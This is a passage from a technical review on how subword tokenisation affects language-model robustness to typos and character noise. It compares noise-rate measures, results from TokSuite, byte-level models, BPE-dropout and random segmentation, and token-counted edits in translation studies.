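| Byte-pair encoding (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| Byte-pair encoding (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

The ratio falls towards 4 at higher noise rates, which gives the paper's headline figure of 4 to 10 times.

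The models' scores also fell more with character noise than with word deletion. The embedding models kept 87% to 89% of their clean score when 10% of words were deleted, but only 51% to 63% when 10% of characters were replaced. The gap was similar when the models retrieved scientific documents for a noisy query: they kept 92% to 97% of their score with word deletion and 56% to 77% with character noise.

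The language models' output did not change in proportion to token distance. Replacing characters produced a token distance more than six times as large as deleting words did, but the average divergence in output was less than twice as large (0.30 compared with 0.17). The divergence has a ceiling of 0.69, which may compress the difference, but neither average is close to it.

### Why equal noise rates damage different numbers of words

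Character noise leaves a five-letter word intact only if it changes none of the letters. At a rate of 10% per letter, the probability of this is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the noise damages 41% of five-letter words, whereas word deletion at a rate of 10% per word removes 10% of them.

| Noise rate | Five-letter words with a changed character | Words deleted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 5% | 4.5 |
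| 10% | 41% | 10% | 4.1 |
| 30% | 83% | 30% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 1.9 |

The matched-rate problem is that equal percentages of different units, such as characters and words, are not equal amounts of noise. Character noise also damages long words more often than short ones. Changing each character with 10% probability damages 65% of ten-letter words but only 27% of three-letter words such as *the*, whereas word deletion removes both equally often.

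People who evaluate text recognition have long faced the same problem. The University of Greifswald's *Word Error Rate & Character Error Rate*, a guide to evaluating handwriting recognition, says that a good system should misread no more than 5% of characters, but that its word error rate can still be high. If the errors fell independently, a 5% character error rate would leave a mistake in 23% of five-letter words.

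The number of damaged words accounts for much of the headline figure. Single edits average 2.7 to 3.7 tokens for a changed character and 1.0 to 1.7 for a deleted word. The ratio is therefore only 1.6 to 3.7, depending on which figures belong to the same tokeniser.

In a passage of 1,000 five-letter words, a 10% rate means about 500 letter changes but only 100 word deletions. If each letter change adds 1.6 to 3.7 times as many token edits as a word deletion, five times as many changes would give a ratio of 8 to 18. The measured ratio is lower, partly because the 500 changes fall in only about 410 words, and a second change to a word that the first has already broken up usually adds fewer token edits.

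There are 4.1 times as many damaged words as deleted ones, and dividing the measured ratios by this number shows that each damaged word causes roughly 1.5 to 2.4 times as many token edits as a deleted one. The undivided ratio falls at higher rates because fewer undamaged words remain for character noise to affect. At 50%, nearly all words are already damaged.

### Matching the number of damaged words

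The embedding results allow a rough comparison of word deletion and character replacement when both damage the same share of words. Tao and colleagues fitted each model's remaining score with a curve of the form e^(−kε), where ε is the noise rate and k the decay rate. For word deletion, k was about 1.5 in all nine models, so deleting 41% of words should leave about e^(−0.615), or 54%, of the clean score. Replacing 10% of characters, which damages about the same share of words, left 51% to 63%.

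By this estimate, a word with a typo in it degrades an embedding model's results about as much as a missing word. The estimate is rough because words vary in length and character noise tends to damage longer words, which often carry more of the meaning. It still suggests that the large gap at equal noise rates comes mainly from the number of words affected.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *How Perturbations Propagate*. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models on 300 Wikipedia passages. They measured output divergence, which is the edit distance between the texts a model generates from the clean and noisy inputs, divided by the length of the longer text. The table gives the results for the smallest GPT-2.

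| Noise | 5% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters replaced at random | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Words replaced at random | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Tokens replaced at random | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

At a rate of 5%, character noise changed the output more than twice as much as word replacement did. But changing 5% of characters damages about 23% of five-letter words. Replacing 30% of words gave a divergence of 0.57, close to the 0.54 from character noise. Interpolating between the measured rates gives about 0.47 for replacing 23% of words, so here too most of the gap disappears when similar shares of words are affected.

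Chan and colleagues also found that the ranking can depend on the measure. At a rate of 50%, character noise had the highest output divergence, but its average surprisal was 6.7, compared with 8.6 for replaced words and 10.2 for replaced tokens. Surprisal under character noise fell from 7.2 at a rate of 30% to 6.7 at 50%.

A likely reason is that surprisal is averaged per token. Heavy character noise breaks text into many short tokens, often single characters, and the vocabulary contains few of these, whereas random tokens are drawn from all of it. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a surprisal of 10.8, close to the value measured for random tokens. A lower surprisal per token therefore does not mean the model handled the damaged text better.

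### How much models differ from one another

Tao and colleagues mainly asked whether different models decline in the same way. They divided each model's score at every noise level by its clean score, then computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across models divided by their mean, and averaged it over the noise levels.

| Models and readout | Words deleted | Characters replaced |
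|---|---|---|
| Embedding models, sentence similarity | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Embedding models, document retrieval | 2.2% | 17.1% |
| Language models, 1 − JS | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Language models, JS divided by its highest level | 5.7% | 7.0% |

The embedding models' decay rates were much higher for character noise (5.68 to 8.70) than for word deletion (1.41 to 1.57).

In language models, the size of the contrast depends on the readout. The main readout, 1 minus the divergence, can't fall below 0.31 even when a model is badly disturbed. When Tao and colleagues divided each model's divergence by that model's highest level, character noise still produced the larger spread, but only by a factor of 1.2. Most of the variation in language models came from the sentences and the random noise. The choice of model accounted for 0.7% of the variance with word deletion and 4.6% with character noise.

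The matched-rate problem affects the spread between models less than it affects the comparison of average damage. The embedding models kept 63% to 65% of their score with 30% of words deleted, and 51% to 63% with 10% of characters replaced. The average losses are not very far apart, but the spread is 2 percentage points for word deletion and 12 for character replacement. Greater damage therefore doesn't fully explain why the models differ more under character noise.

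Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenisers splitting the same typo in different ways. They first show that models with a common tokeniser differ less. The coefficient of variation under character noise was 14.2% across all nine embedding models, but 5.6% within the MiniLM group and 8.6% within the BERT group.

That comparison can't isolate the tokeniser's effect. Models in each group also share an architecture, and only two of the nine models belong to the MiniLM group. The paper gives a single token distance for MiniLM and BGE, a BERT model, which suggests that the two groups use much the same tokeniser. If so, some of the fall within each group must come from similarities other than the tokeniser.

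### Concentrating the noise in blocks

A second experiment kept the total share of corrupted characters fixed but placed the errors in blocks. With single-character blocks, the token distance was 0.73 of the clean length, and the coefficient of variation across the embedding models was 14.3%. As the blocks grew to 12 characters, both fell steadily, to 0.36 and 5.6%.

The token distance halved and the spread between models fell by more than half, while the number of changed characters stayed the same. This is good evidence against using the character rate alone to describe noise.

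The result is weaker evidence that token distance causes the change in behaviour, because longer blocks also damage fewer words. The starting distance of 0.73 suggests a character error rate of about 10%. At that rate, single-character errors damage 41% of five-letter words, while 12-character blocks damage only about 13%, since each block covers two or three neighbouring words. The token distance per damaged word would rise by about half. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary token distance while damaging the same words.

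*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines its noise rate as the share of words damaged. Each damaged word has one error, either a letter replaced by its keyboard neighbour or two adjacent letters swapped. At a rate of 10%, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on school mathematics problems fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with replaced letters and 56.9% with swaps. Adding filler such as "um" left accuracy at 84.0%. Accuracy therefore fell a long way with typos even without the extra damage that corrupting 10% of characters would cause.

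### A model that reads characters

If character noise is harmful because it breaks up tokens, it should do less harm to a model that reads one character at a time. Tao and colleagues tested this by comparing CANINE, a character-level model, with three subword models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT). They trained all four the same way to produce sentence embeddings.

When 10% of characters were replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%, averaging 53%. All four models kept 85% to 90% when 10% of words were deleted.

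The result supports the explanation, but only for part of the loss. CANINE lost 30% of its score without any amplification, while the subword models lost 47% on average. If the models were otherwise comparable, amplification would account for about 17 of those 47 points. CANINE also has a different architecture and earlier training, so even that share is uncertain.

In CANINE, token distance is character distance, so replacing 10% of characters and deleting 10% of words give similar normalised distances, both about 0.1. But replacing characters lowered the model's score by 30%, while deleting words lowered it by only 10% to 15%. The replacements affect four times as many words as the deletions, which a count of edits does not reflect.

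### Equal token distances with unequal effects

The paper's most direct counter-evidence comes from subword models, where a word edit moved the model's representation of the text about three times as far as a character edit at the same token distance. Tao and colleagues suggest that removing a content word takes away more than respelling it does. They conclude that token distance helps explain the effect of noise but does not fully determine it.

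For single edits, the threefold difference roughly cancels out the amplification. One changed character causes 1.6 to 3.7 times as many token edits as one deleted word, but each has about a third of the effect. If the effects simply add up, a changed character would move the representation between 0.5 and 1.2 times as far as a deleted word. Counting token edits would make the changed character look like the larger change, although its effect on the representation may be the same or smaller.

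*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It reports that most word-level edits kept a sentence's embedding close to the clean one, while many character edits moved it much further. But it doesn't compare edits with equal token distance, and the effect also depends on the kind of word edit. In the GPT-2 results, replacing 5% of words with synonyms changed the output by 0.13, compared with 0.21 for random words.

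Chan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by holding the edited positions fixed. They used HotFlip, an attack that uses a model's gradients to find replacement tokens likely to raise its surprisal. A control version had random tokens in the same positions, so both versions were essentially the same token distance from the original.

At an attack rate of 5%, output divergence in the smallest GPT-2 was 0.25 for the attack and 0.18 for the random tokens. At 30%, the figures were 0.64 and 0.57. The attack also had the larger average effect in the other five models. Surprisal rose more under the attack as well, but the attack selects tokens to raise surprisal, so the change in the generated text is more informative.

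The measurements inside the model can't show how far character noise moves its representations, because the similarity score compares vectors at the same position in two token sequences. When a typo adds tokens, the score compares vectors for different parts of the text at every later position. A low score may therefore reflect this shift as well as a change in the model's processing.

### Which words the noise hits

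Zhu and colleagues measured fragmentation, the number of new tokens that the noise introduces divided by the length of the clean prompt. This is close to token distance but ignores token order. In 4,160 cases where a model had answered the clean question correctly, an increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 1.93, a larger increase than for any other measure they tried.

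That analysis combined noise rates from 5% to 30% without controlling for the rate. Higher rates produce more fragmentation, but they also damage more words, so part of the association may come from the number of damaged words.

A smaller test with Llama-3.3-70B broke the association. It used 100 school mathematics problems for each condition.

| Noise | Share of words affected | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
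|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 95% |
| Keyboard typos | 10% | 0.035 | 90% |
| Swapped letters | 10% | 0.048 | 79% |
| Scanning errors | 10% | 0.061 | 91% |
| Scanning errors | 20% | 0.154 | 93% |

Scanning errors at the higher rate produced three times as much fragmentation as swaps but hardly reduced accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors produce familiar pieces of words, while swaps produce rare ones.

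Some errors may also arise because the noise changes a number in the problem. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which may be only one token edit but changes the correct answer. In a separate analysis of swaps on four smaller models, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong when the noise hit a number, compared with 33% when it didn't. The share of corrupted tokens did not predict errors once the analysis accounted for whether a number was hit. Some of the apparent loss of robustness may therefore come from models correctly solving a changed problem.

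The researchers then varied the location of the noise in mathematics problems that contained an added irrelevant sentence. They damaged either the relevant text or an equally long part of the irrelevant sentence. Accuracy fell by 21.0 percentage points when they damaged the relevant text and by 2.5 when they damaged the irrelevant sentence. A token count doesn't distinguish between these two changes, although only the first affects information needed to solve the problem.

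### Different responses with the same tokeniser

Training can change how a model responds to noise even when its tokeniser stays the same. Tao and colleagues took eight text encoders with different architectures and trained each to produce similar vectors for sentences with related meanings. After this training, the coefficient of variation fell from 14.3% to 2.8% under word deletion and from 29.7% to 13.0% under character noise. Each model kept its tokeniser, so the training must account for both reductions.

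The decay rates of individual models show the same effect. Under character noise, the original BERT-large had a decay rate of 24.2. Two sentence-embedding models with the same architecture and tokeniser had rates of 7.2 and 8.0, so their scores fell about a third as fast on the same token sequences.

Training on noisy text also reduced language models' average divergence at a 10% character rate, from 0.30 to 0.17. The models became less alike, with the coefficient of variation rising from 4.9% to about 12%. The gain was clearest under heavy noise. With 30% of characters replaced, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct classified the sentiment of 74% of film reviews correctly after such training, compared with 55% after ordinary fine-tuning. On a news classification task, however, its accuracy on clean text was 72% instead of 76%.

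Even without noisy training, models with the same tokeniser can differ from each other nearly as much as the full set of models does. With 10% of characters replaced, the seven Qwen2.5 models had divergences from 0.27 to 0.36, while the range for all 18 language models was 0.24 to 0.36. The 7-billion-parameter base model had a divergence of 0.27 and its instruction-tuned version 0.32.

Token distance can also rank models in the wrong order. GTR-T5's tokeniser had the largest distance under character noise, 0.86, but its score declined more slowly than any other embedding model's. The MiniLM and BGE models had a smaller distance, 0.72, and their scores declined about 40% to 50% faster.

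Token distance is most useful for comparing similar kinds of noise on one model. Measurements from comparable models may better predict how another model will respond. Tao and colleagues averaged the character-noise curves of all but one language model and used the result, without token distance, to predict the remaining model's divergence with a mean absolute error of 3.5%.

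## Do some tokenisers or training methods make models more robust?

Changing the training method makes a larger and more certain difference to robustness than changing only the tokeniser. Translation models trained with each word split in several ways lose roughly a third less quality to artificial misspellings. No tokeniser is best against every kind of change. Larger models also lose less quality to typos, even with the same tokeniser.

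The question first came up in machine translation. Belinkov and Bisk gave their answer in the title of a 2018 paper, *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (Niu, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Finnish, where the verb *tuntuu* ("seems") is misspelled as *tumtuu*. That one wrong letter changed the system's translation of the sentence from "It certainly seems very likely" to "It will probably darken quite probably".

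### Fourteen models with different tokenisers

Published models differ in their training data, size and architecture as well as their tokenisers, so comparing them can't isolate the tokeniser's effect. *TokSuite* therefore trained fourteen models of about one billion parameters each on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. The models started from the same parameter values, including the same initial vector for any token that two vocabularies shared.

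The team tested them on about 5,000 multiple-choice items, mostly built from 40 easy questions such as the capital of France. Native speakers translated the questions and wrote altered versions with typos, missing accents, informal spellings and other changes. Smaller sets cover arithmetic and science. The score is the relative drop in accuracy, meaning the drop divided by the accuracy on the unaltered questions, so a fall from 90% to 72% scores 0.20.

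The table gives results for nine of the tokenisers. Noise here includes keyboard slips, scanning errors, deleted letters and missing spaces. The last column averages all eleven categories of change.

| Tokeniser | Vocabulary size | English noise | Noise in other languages | Unicode styling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
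| BLOOM | 250,680 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 259 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Comma | 64,000 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2 | 128,256 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Aya | 255,029 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

Many of these differences are too small to rank the tokenisers. Nine of the fourteen have averages between 0.24 and 0.27. When the team trained the Llama-3.2 model from three random starting points, its averages were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27, so chance in training can produce the same spread. The team reports that most of the differences it discusses are statistically significant, but it trained only one model for most tokenisers, so its tests can't account for chance in training.

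TokenMonster's average of 0.17 does stand out. Its tokeniser has a small, English-only vocabulary and looks ahead before choosing a split. It also gives a word the same token with or without a leading space. The team suggests that this consistency explains the result, and the scores for capitalised text fit that explanation. Capitalising the questions caused an average drop of 0.14 across the models but no drop for TokenMonster's model.

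Little of TokenMonster's lead comes from handling typos, though. The two noise categories account for about a ninth of its advantage over the average tokeniser, while scientific notation accounts for about a quarter.

A model with a small relative drop can also have a low score. TokenMonster's model answered 88% of the unaltered English questions correctly, while Llama-3.2's answered all of them. Applying their relative drops on English noise gives about 79% for TokenMonster and 85% for Llama-3.2, so Llama-3.2 would still answer more noisy questions correctly despite being less robust. Niu and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary translation systems. One falls from a score of 40 to 38 when the input is noisy, and the other stays at 37. The first is less robust but still the better choice for noisy text.

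XGLM's average is good because its tokeniser applies NFKC, which converts styled letters into ordinary ones. This limited its drop on Unicode styling to 0.11, compared with an average of 0.53. Without that category, XGLM's average would be 0.23, the same as Llama-3.2's. The conversion also discards information, so a model with this tokeniser can't distinguish a superscript 2 from an ordinary 2 or produce the superscript in its output.

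Formatting can matter as much as spelling. In one science question, all fourteen models recognised `m^3` as a unit of volume, but only eight did when it was written `$m^3$`, and only two when it was written `$m^{3}$`.

### Bytes instead of subwords

On English noise, ByT5's drop of 0.14 was no better than GPT-2's, even though ByT5 reads single bytes and a typo can't set off a chain of failed merges. If typos did harm mainly by breaking words into unfamiliar tokens, ByT5 should have been the most robust to them.

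The gap is more striking for typos alone, where accuracy fell by 0.17 for ByT5's model and 0.08 for Llama-3.2's. Yet a typo such as *doctro* for *doctor* gives a far smaller normalised token distance in ByT5 than in Llama-3.2. With about 40 base questions, the difference in accuracy may be only three or four answers, so it doesn't show that bytes are worse. But there is no sign of the large advantage that the token distances would suggest.

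ByT5 did better on other tests. It had the smallest drop of any model on English spelling and grammar errors (0.04) and tied for the smallest drop on noise in other languages. Inserting invisible zero-width characters slightly raised its accuracy.

Part of the explanation may be that ByT5's model was trained on less text. All the models were given the same number of training tokens, but a byte covers much less text than a subword token. ByT5's 100 billion tokens came to 100 gigabytes, compared with 264 for GPT-2 and 452 for Llama-3.2.

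The team checked whether the amount of text mattered by retraining four models on identical text, but ByT5 wasn't among them. In the main comparison, the average drop was 0.22 for Comma and 0.26 for the other three (Llama-3.2, Gemma-2 and Qwen-3). With identical text, all four fell between 0.23 and 0.25, and Comma lost its lead. The team takes the results as evidence that the amount of text doesn't explain robustness. The results also suggest that the differences among these four tokenisers were small to begin with.

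Noise also removes information that no tokeniser can restore. Deleting the spaces in Pinyin, which is Chinese written in Latin letters, caused the largest drop of any noise category, averaging 0.53. ByT5's model still lost 0.43. The character-level encoder that Tao and colleagues tested also lost much of its score to character noise.

The main drawback of using bytes is that sequences are longer. ByT5 uses 4.4 tokens for an average English word and 7.7 for a Farsi one. Across the five languages, it averages 5.8 tokens per word, compared with 1.5 for mBERT.

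A related approach lets the model learn how to group bytes into longer units as it trains. *TokSuite* left such models out of its controlled comparison because their segmentation is part of their architecture, but it tested one published example, BLT-1B. Its average drop was 0.21, the same as for the published Llama-3.2-1B. Its drop was slightly smaller on English noise (0.06 compared with 0.08) and larger on noise in other languages (0.23 compared with 0.18). The two models were trained differently, so this is weak evidence about whether learned grouping helps or hurts robustness.

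A trained subword model can also be converted to predict bytes without retraining. A method by Phan and colleagues calculates the probability of each next byte from the model's token probabilities. *TokSuite* applied this method to its Gemma-2 model, and the average drop fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

That improvement is misleading because average accuracy on the unaltered questions also fell, from 86% to 65%. In English, the relative drop from noise stayed at 0.16 while accuracy on the clean questions fell from 98% to 78%, so the converted model would answer fewer noisy questions correctly. It also took several hours to process 40 examples, instead of a few minutes.

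### Model size and training

*TokSuite* concludes that tokeniser design matters more for robustness than model size or length of training. Its results support this for some kinds of change but not for typos. It trained models of three sizes with the Llama-3.2 tokeniser.

| Parameters | English noise | Noise in other languages | Unicode styling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
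| 1 billion | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 7 billion | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The average hardly changes between the smallest model and the largest, but the drop on English noise more than halves. That range is slightly wider than the range across the fourteen tokenisers (0.10 to 0.19). The drop on Unicode styling doesn't shrink, perhaps because the training data contained too few styled letters for the models to learn what they stand for.

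Published models that share a tokeniser with a *TokSuite* model support the same conclusion. On English noise, Gemma-2-2B had a drop of 0.02 and Qwen3-1.7B had a drop of 0.06, while their *TokSuite* counterparts each had a drop of 0.16. The tokeniser can't explain these differences because it is the same within each pair. Gemma-2-2B trained on 2 trillion tokens, about twenty times as many as the *TokSuite* models, but it also differs from them in architecture and data, so the extra training may not explain the whole improvement.

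These questions are very easy, which may make the larger models look more robust than they are. The 9-billion-parameter model that Zhu and colleagues tested lost far more accuracy to typos on school mathematics.

### What the merge budget changes

A larger merge budget usually increases the token distance that a typo causes, so it might also make a trained model more fragile. Testing this properly would require training the same model with several merge budgets and then misspelling its input. Two well-known studies varied the merge budget, but they did so to learn how it affects translation quality.

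According to *BPE-Dropout*, Ding, Renduchintala and Duh (2019) found in *A Call for Prudent Choice of Subword Merge Operations* that small vocabularies work better with little training data and large ones with plenty. In *What changes when you randomly choose BPE merge operations?*, Sälevä and Lignos (2023) translated English into four languages with three merge budgets. They trained each system ten times and averaged its BLEU scores for translation quality.

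| Target language | 2,000 merges | 5,000 merges | 32,000 merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 18.1 | 18.0 | 16.1 |
| Finnish | 16.4 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| German | 24.6 | 24.8 | 25.5 |
| Uzbek | 47.3 | 46.8 | 48.6 |

The largest budget hurt Estonian and Finnish but helped German and Uzbek. Data size doesn't explain this, since German had the largest data set of the four and Uzbek the smallest.

Sälevä and Lignos also chose the merges at random instead of always taking the most frequent pair. In one version, a pair's chance of selection was proportional to its frequency. This lowered the scores for Estonian, Finnish and German by between 0.2 and 0.7 points, and the results for Uzbek varied more. When they instead chose uniformly among all the pairs in the corpus, the token sequences became about three times as long, but the scores for Estonian and Finnish still fell only a little. German scores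 fell by about 2 to 2.6 points and Uzbek scores by 7 to 9.

Two tokenisers can therefore have different merge lists and translate clean text almost equally well. They may still react differently to a typo, as the tie between `e s` and `s t` in the toy tokeniser showed. A good score on clean text is no evidence that a merge list keeps token distances small.

*TokSuite* lists nine of its tokenisers as byte-pair encoders. Among these, the drop on English noise tends to rise with vocabulary size, from 0.11 for Comma (64,000 tokens) to 0.19 for Aya (255,029). Phi-3 is an exception, with a drop of 0.17 and only 32,064 tokens. For typos alone the trend disappears, and Aya's drop is half of Comma's (0.10 compared with 0.20). The tokenisers also differ in their training text, their pre-tokens and the languages they cover, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of vocabulary size.

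### BPE-dropout

Training on noisy text, as Tao and colleagues did, directly prepares a model for typos. BPE-dropout keeps the tokeniser's merge list but randomly skips some merges during training, so the model is trained on the same word split into different pieces, with no misspellings added.

At each step, the program drops each possible merge with probability p, usually 0.1, and applies the highest-ranked one that remains. A dropped merge can return at the next step. The program stops when no merge is possible or when it has dropped every possible merge. After training, p is 0, so the model receives only canonical segmentations.

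In the toy tokeniser, dropping one merge can leave *newest* as many token edits from `newest_` as the typo *newst* is. The first three merges turn *newest* into `n e w est_`, and the only possible next merge is `n` + `e`. If the program drops that merge, no others can apply, so the word stays in four pieces.

Following every possible path with p = 0.1 gives these probabilities:

| Segmentation of *newest* | Probability | Token distance from `newest_` |
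|---|---|---|
| `newest_` | 72% | 0 |
| `ne w est_` | 9% | 3 |
| `new est_` | 8% | 2 |
| `n e w est_` | 7% | 4 |
| All others | 4% | 3 to 7 |

In this kind of training, `new` would appear as a separate token in about 9% of the occurrences of *newest*. `s` would appear alone in only about 1%, because the program gets several chances to make the first merge. Dropout therefore trains the model much more on pieces that late merges absorb than on single letters, although a typo can produce both.

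*BPE-Dropout* tested translation models on misspelled input. It changed each source word with 10% probability by deleting, inserting or replacing one character. The models had trained on 4 million to 16 million sentence pairs without artificial misspellings.

| Translation | Standard, clean | Standard, misspelled | Dropout, clean | Dropout, misspelled | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
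| English to German | 27.4 | 24.5 | 28.0 | 26.0 | 33% |
| German to English | 32.7 | 29.7 | 34.2 | 32.0 | 28% |
| English to French, 4 million pairs | 33.4 | 30.3 | 33.9 | 32.1 | 44% |
| English to French, 16 million pairs | 34.4 | 31.2 | 34.8 | 32.9 | 40% |

Standard models lost about 3 BLEU points to the misspellings, and models trained with dropout lost about 2. Both used the same tokeniser at test time, so the misspellings caused the same token distances and only the models' responses to them differed.

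Dropout adds more time to training than to translation. It makes the training sentences about 25% longer in tokens, and the models often needed more steps before they stopped improving. For English to French with 4 million pairs, the number of training batches rose from 100,000 to 321,000 with dropout on the source side only, and to 600,000 with dropout on both sides. With 16 million pairs and dropout on the source side only, it didn't rise. Translation took about 3% longer.

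Models trained with a high dropout rate p couldn't translate, because they had trained on something close to single characters and then received whole words. With 16 million sentence pairs, dropout on both the source and target text also lowered the score on clean text from 34.4 to 33.7.

Niu and colleagues confirmed the benefit in eight translation directions. They measured robustness as the score on misspelled text divided by the score on clean text. This ratio averaged 81% for standard byte-pair encoding, 88% with BPE-dropout and 85% with Kudo's earlier method, which samples segmentations from a unigram tokeniser. BPE-dropout reduced the relative loss by almost two fifths, in line with the original results. For English to German, its advantage grew as they misspelled more words.

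Dropout also made models more robust to changes in capitalisation, although it doesn't introduce such changes during training. Niu and colleagues changed half of the sentences to all capitals, all lower case or title case. English-to-French models kept 84% of their score with standard byte-pair encoding and 94% with dropout.

The benefit didn't clearly carry over to text that people had written online. On two collections of such text, the differences between standard and dropout models were small, and each type sometimes scored higher. In French-to-English translation, both scored 45.8 on one collection, while on the other dropout scored 31.3 and the standard model scored 31.0.

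Niu and colleagues suggest that the training data already contained common natural misspellings. The two tests also measure different things. Real user text has no clean version to compare it with, so its score reflects slang, emojis and unfamiliar subjects as well as typos. A modest gain on misspelled words could be too small to notice in the overall score.

### Random segmentation in language models

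Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, applied the same idea to language models. They began with StochasTok, which picks a token at random, replaces it with two shorter tokens that spell the same text, and repeats. The user sets the number of splits as a multiple of the number of canonical tokens.

StochasTok can't produce every segmentation. For example, it can't split *revolution* into `re vol ution`, because it would first have to produce `revol` or `volution`, and neither is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues therefore added methods that choose with equal probability among all segmentations with a given number of splits.

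They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on spelling questions, such as which of four words ends in *o*, and then tested it on randomly retokenised questions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from canonical to random tokens. The first column shows the number of splits per canonical token during fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning | Accuracy on canonical tokens | Change with random tokens |
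|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 94.0% | −29.8 |
| StochasTok, 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| Equal-probability sampling, 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| StochasTok, 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| Equal-probability sampling, 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 |

Splitting one token in ten removed more than half of the loss, and splitting one in two removed nearly all of it. Accuracy on normal prompts stayed about the same, and running the model took no extra compute.

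The results were similar when Steger and colleagues searched for the most harmful segmentation of each question. The search started from the canonical tokens and repeatedly made whichever small change most favoured a wrong answer. It reduced accuracy from 94% to 6.1% in models fine-tuned on canonical tokens, but only to 69.6% in models fine-tuned with equal-probability sampling.

Questions about letters may exaggerate the benefit, because splitting a word into shorter tokens makes its spelling easier to read. The model trained on the most heavily split text did 6 points better on random tokenisations than on canonical ones. Such a gain is unlikely in tasks that depend on the meaning of whole words.

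BPE-dropout also improved robustness in these tests, but its strength is harder to control. Steger and colleagues applied it repeatedly to one sentence with the Llama 3 tokeniser. It added an average of 0.75 splits at a dropout rate of p = 0.1 and 22 at p = 0.5, where the number ranged from 6 to 44. If most of the sentence's words are single tokens, p = 0.1 lengthened it by only about 4%, far less than the 25% in the translation experiments. The same dropout rate can therefore change segmentation much less with one tokeniser than with another.

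Steger and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much the output of a one-layer model can change, which grows with the square root of the number of token edits. But the proof covers only substitutions, assuming that each edit changes the token at one position. Most retokenisations also change the number of tokens. Splitting a token near the start of a text shifts every later token by one position, so a couple of edits can change the token at hundreds of positions.

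Another approach, which needs no retraining, is to put randomly segmented examples in the prompt. Given ten solved examples before each question, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 70% of randomly tokenised spelling questions when the examples had canonical tokens, and up to 82% when the examples were randomly split. On six general benchmarks, the gains were mostly between 1 and 5 points. However, on one test of common sense, the heaviest splitting reduced accuracy on normally tokenised questions from 68% to 62%.

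Using random segmentation from the start of training had a clearer drawback. Steger and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model with one split for every two tokens. Its perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token) rose from 30 to 53. The model used some of its predictive ability on non-canonical tokens, which an ordinary model rarely needs to produce. Fine-tuning can avoid this by splitting only the question and keeping the answer in canonical tokens.

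That small model was also the only one they tested on real spelling changes, using the *TokSuite* questions. Random segmentation lowered its overall accuracy slightly, from 37.5% to 36.2%. Accuracy rose from 29% to 41% on keyboard errors and fell from 59% to 41% on contractions. These percentages are consistent with 41 questions in each category, so the changes would be a gain of five correct answers and a loss of seven. Random segmentation makes language models much more robust to retokenisation, but this test is too small to show whether it also helps them with typos.

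## Which published results count edits in tokens, and what do the counts mean?

Studies of translation stability, memorisation and watermarking often count edits in tokens, while the main robustness certificates for text count words or characters. A limit of five edits can therefore allow five changed letters, five changed words or a single typo that changes five tokens. Comparisons between models that share a tokeniser are still fair, but a limit stated in tokens allows different texts when the tokeniser changes.

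### Translations that change too much

A one-word change to a sentence should normally cause only a small change in its translation. Fadaee and Monz (2020), in *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, tested this between German and English. They made about 10,000 variations of sentences from standard translation tests, using four kinds of change that usually leave a sentence grammatical:

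- deleting a common adverb;
- raising a number by one to five;
- inserting a word that often occurs in that context;
- changing a person's gender, as from *He* to *She*.

Fadaee and Monz translated each original sentence and its variation with two systems, a recurrent network (an older design) and a Transformer (the design behind current language models). Both used byte-pair encoding with 32,000 merges. For each system, they measured the Levenshtein distance between the two translations and the span from the first change to the last, counting both in subword tokens rather than words.

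They expected a distance of at most 2 and called a change major if the distance and the span both exceeded 10. By this rule, 18% of the recurrent network's translations and 13% of the Transformer's had major changes.

The paper's headline figures, 26% and 19%, are the shares of cases in which human annotators found that the variation changed the quality of the translation. The annotators judged 400 randomly chosen examples. In one example, the source sentence described an accident involving a coach with 43 elderly passengers. Changing 43 to 45 produced a translation about "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger". Because the headline figures come from human judgments rather than edit distance, counting edits in characters would not change them, but it would change the 18% and 13%.

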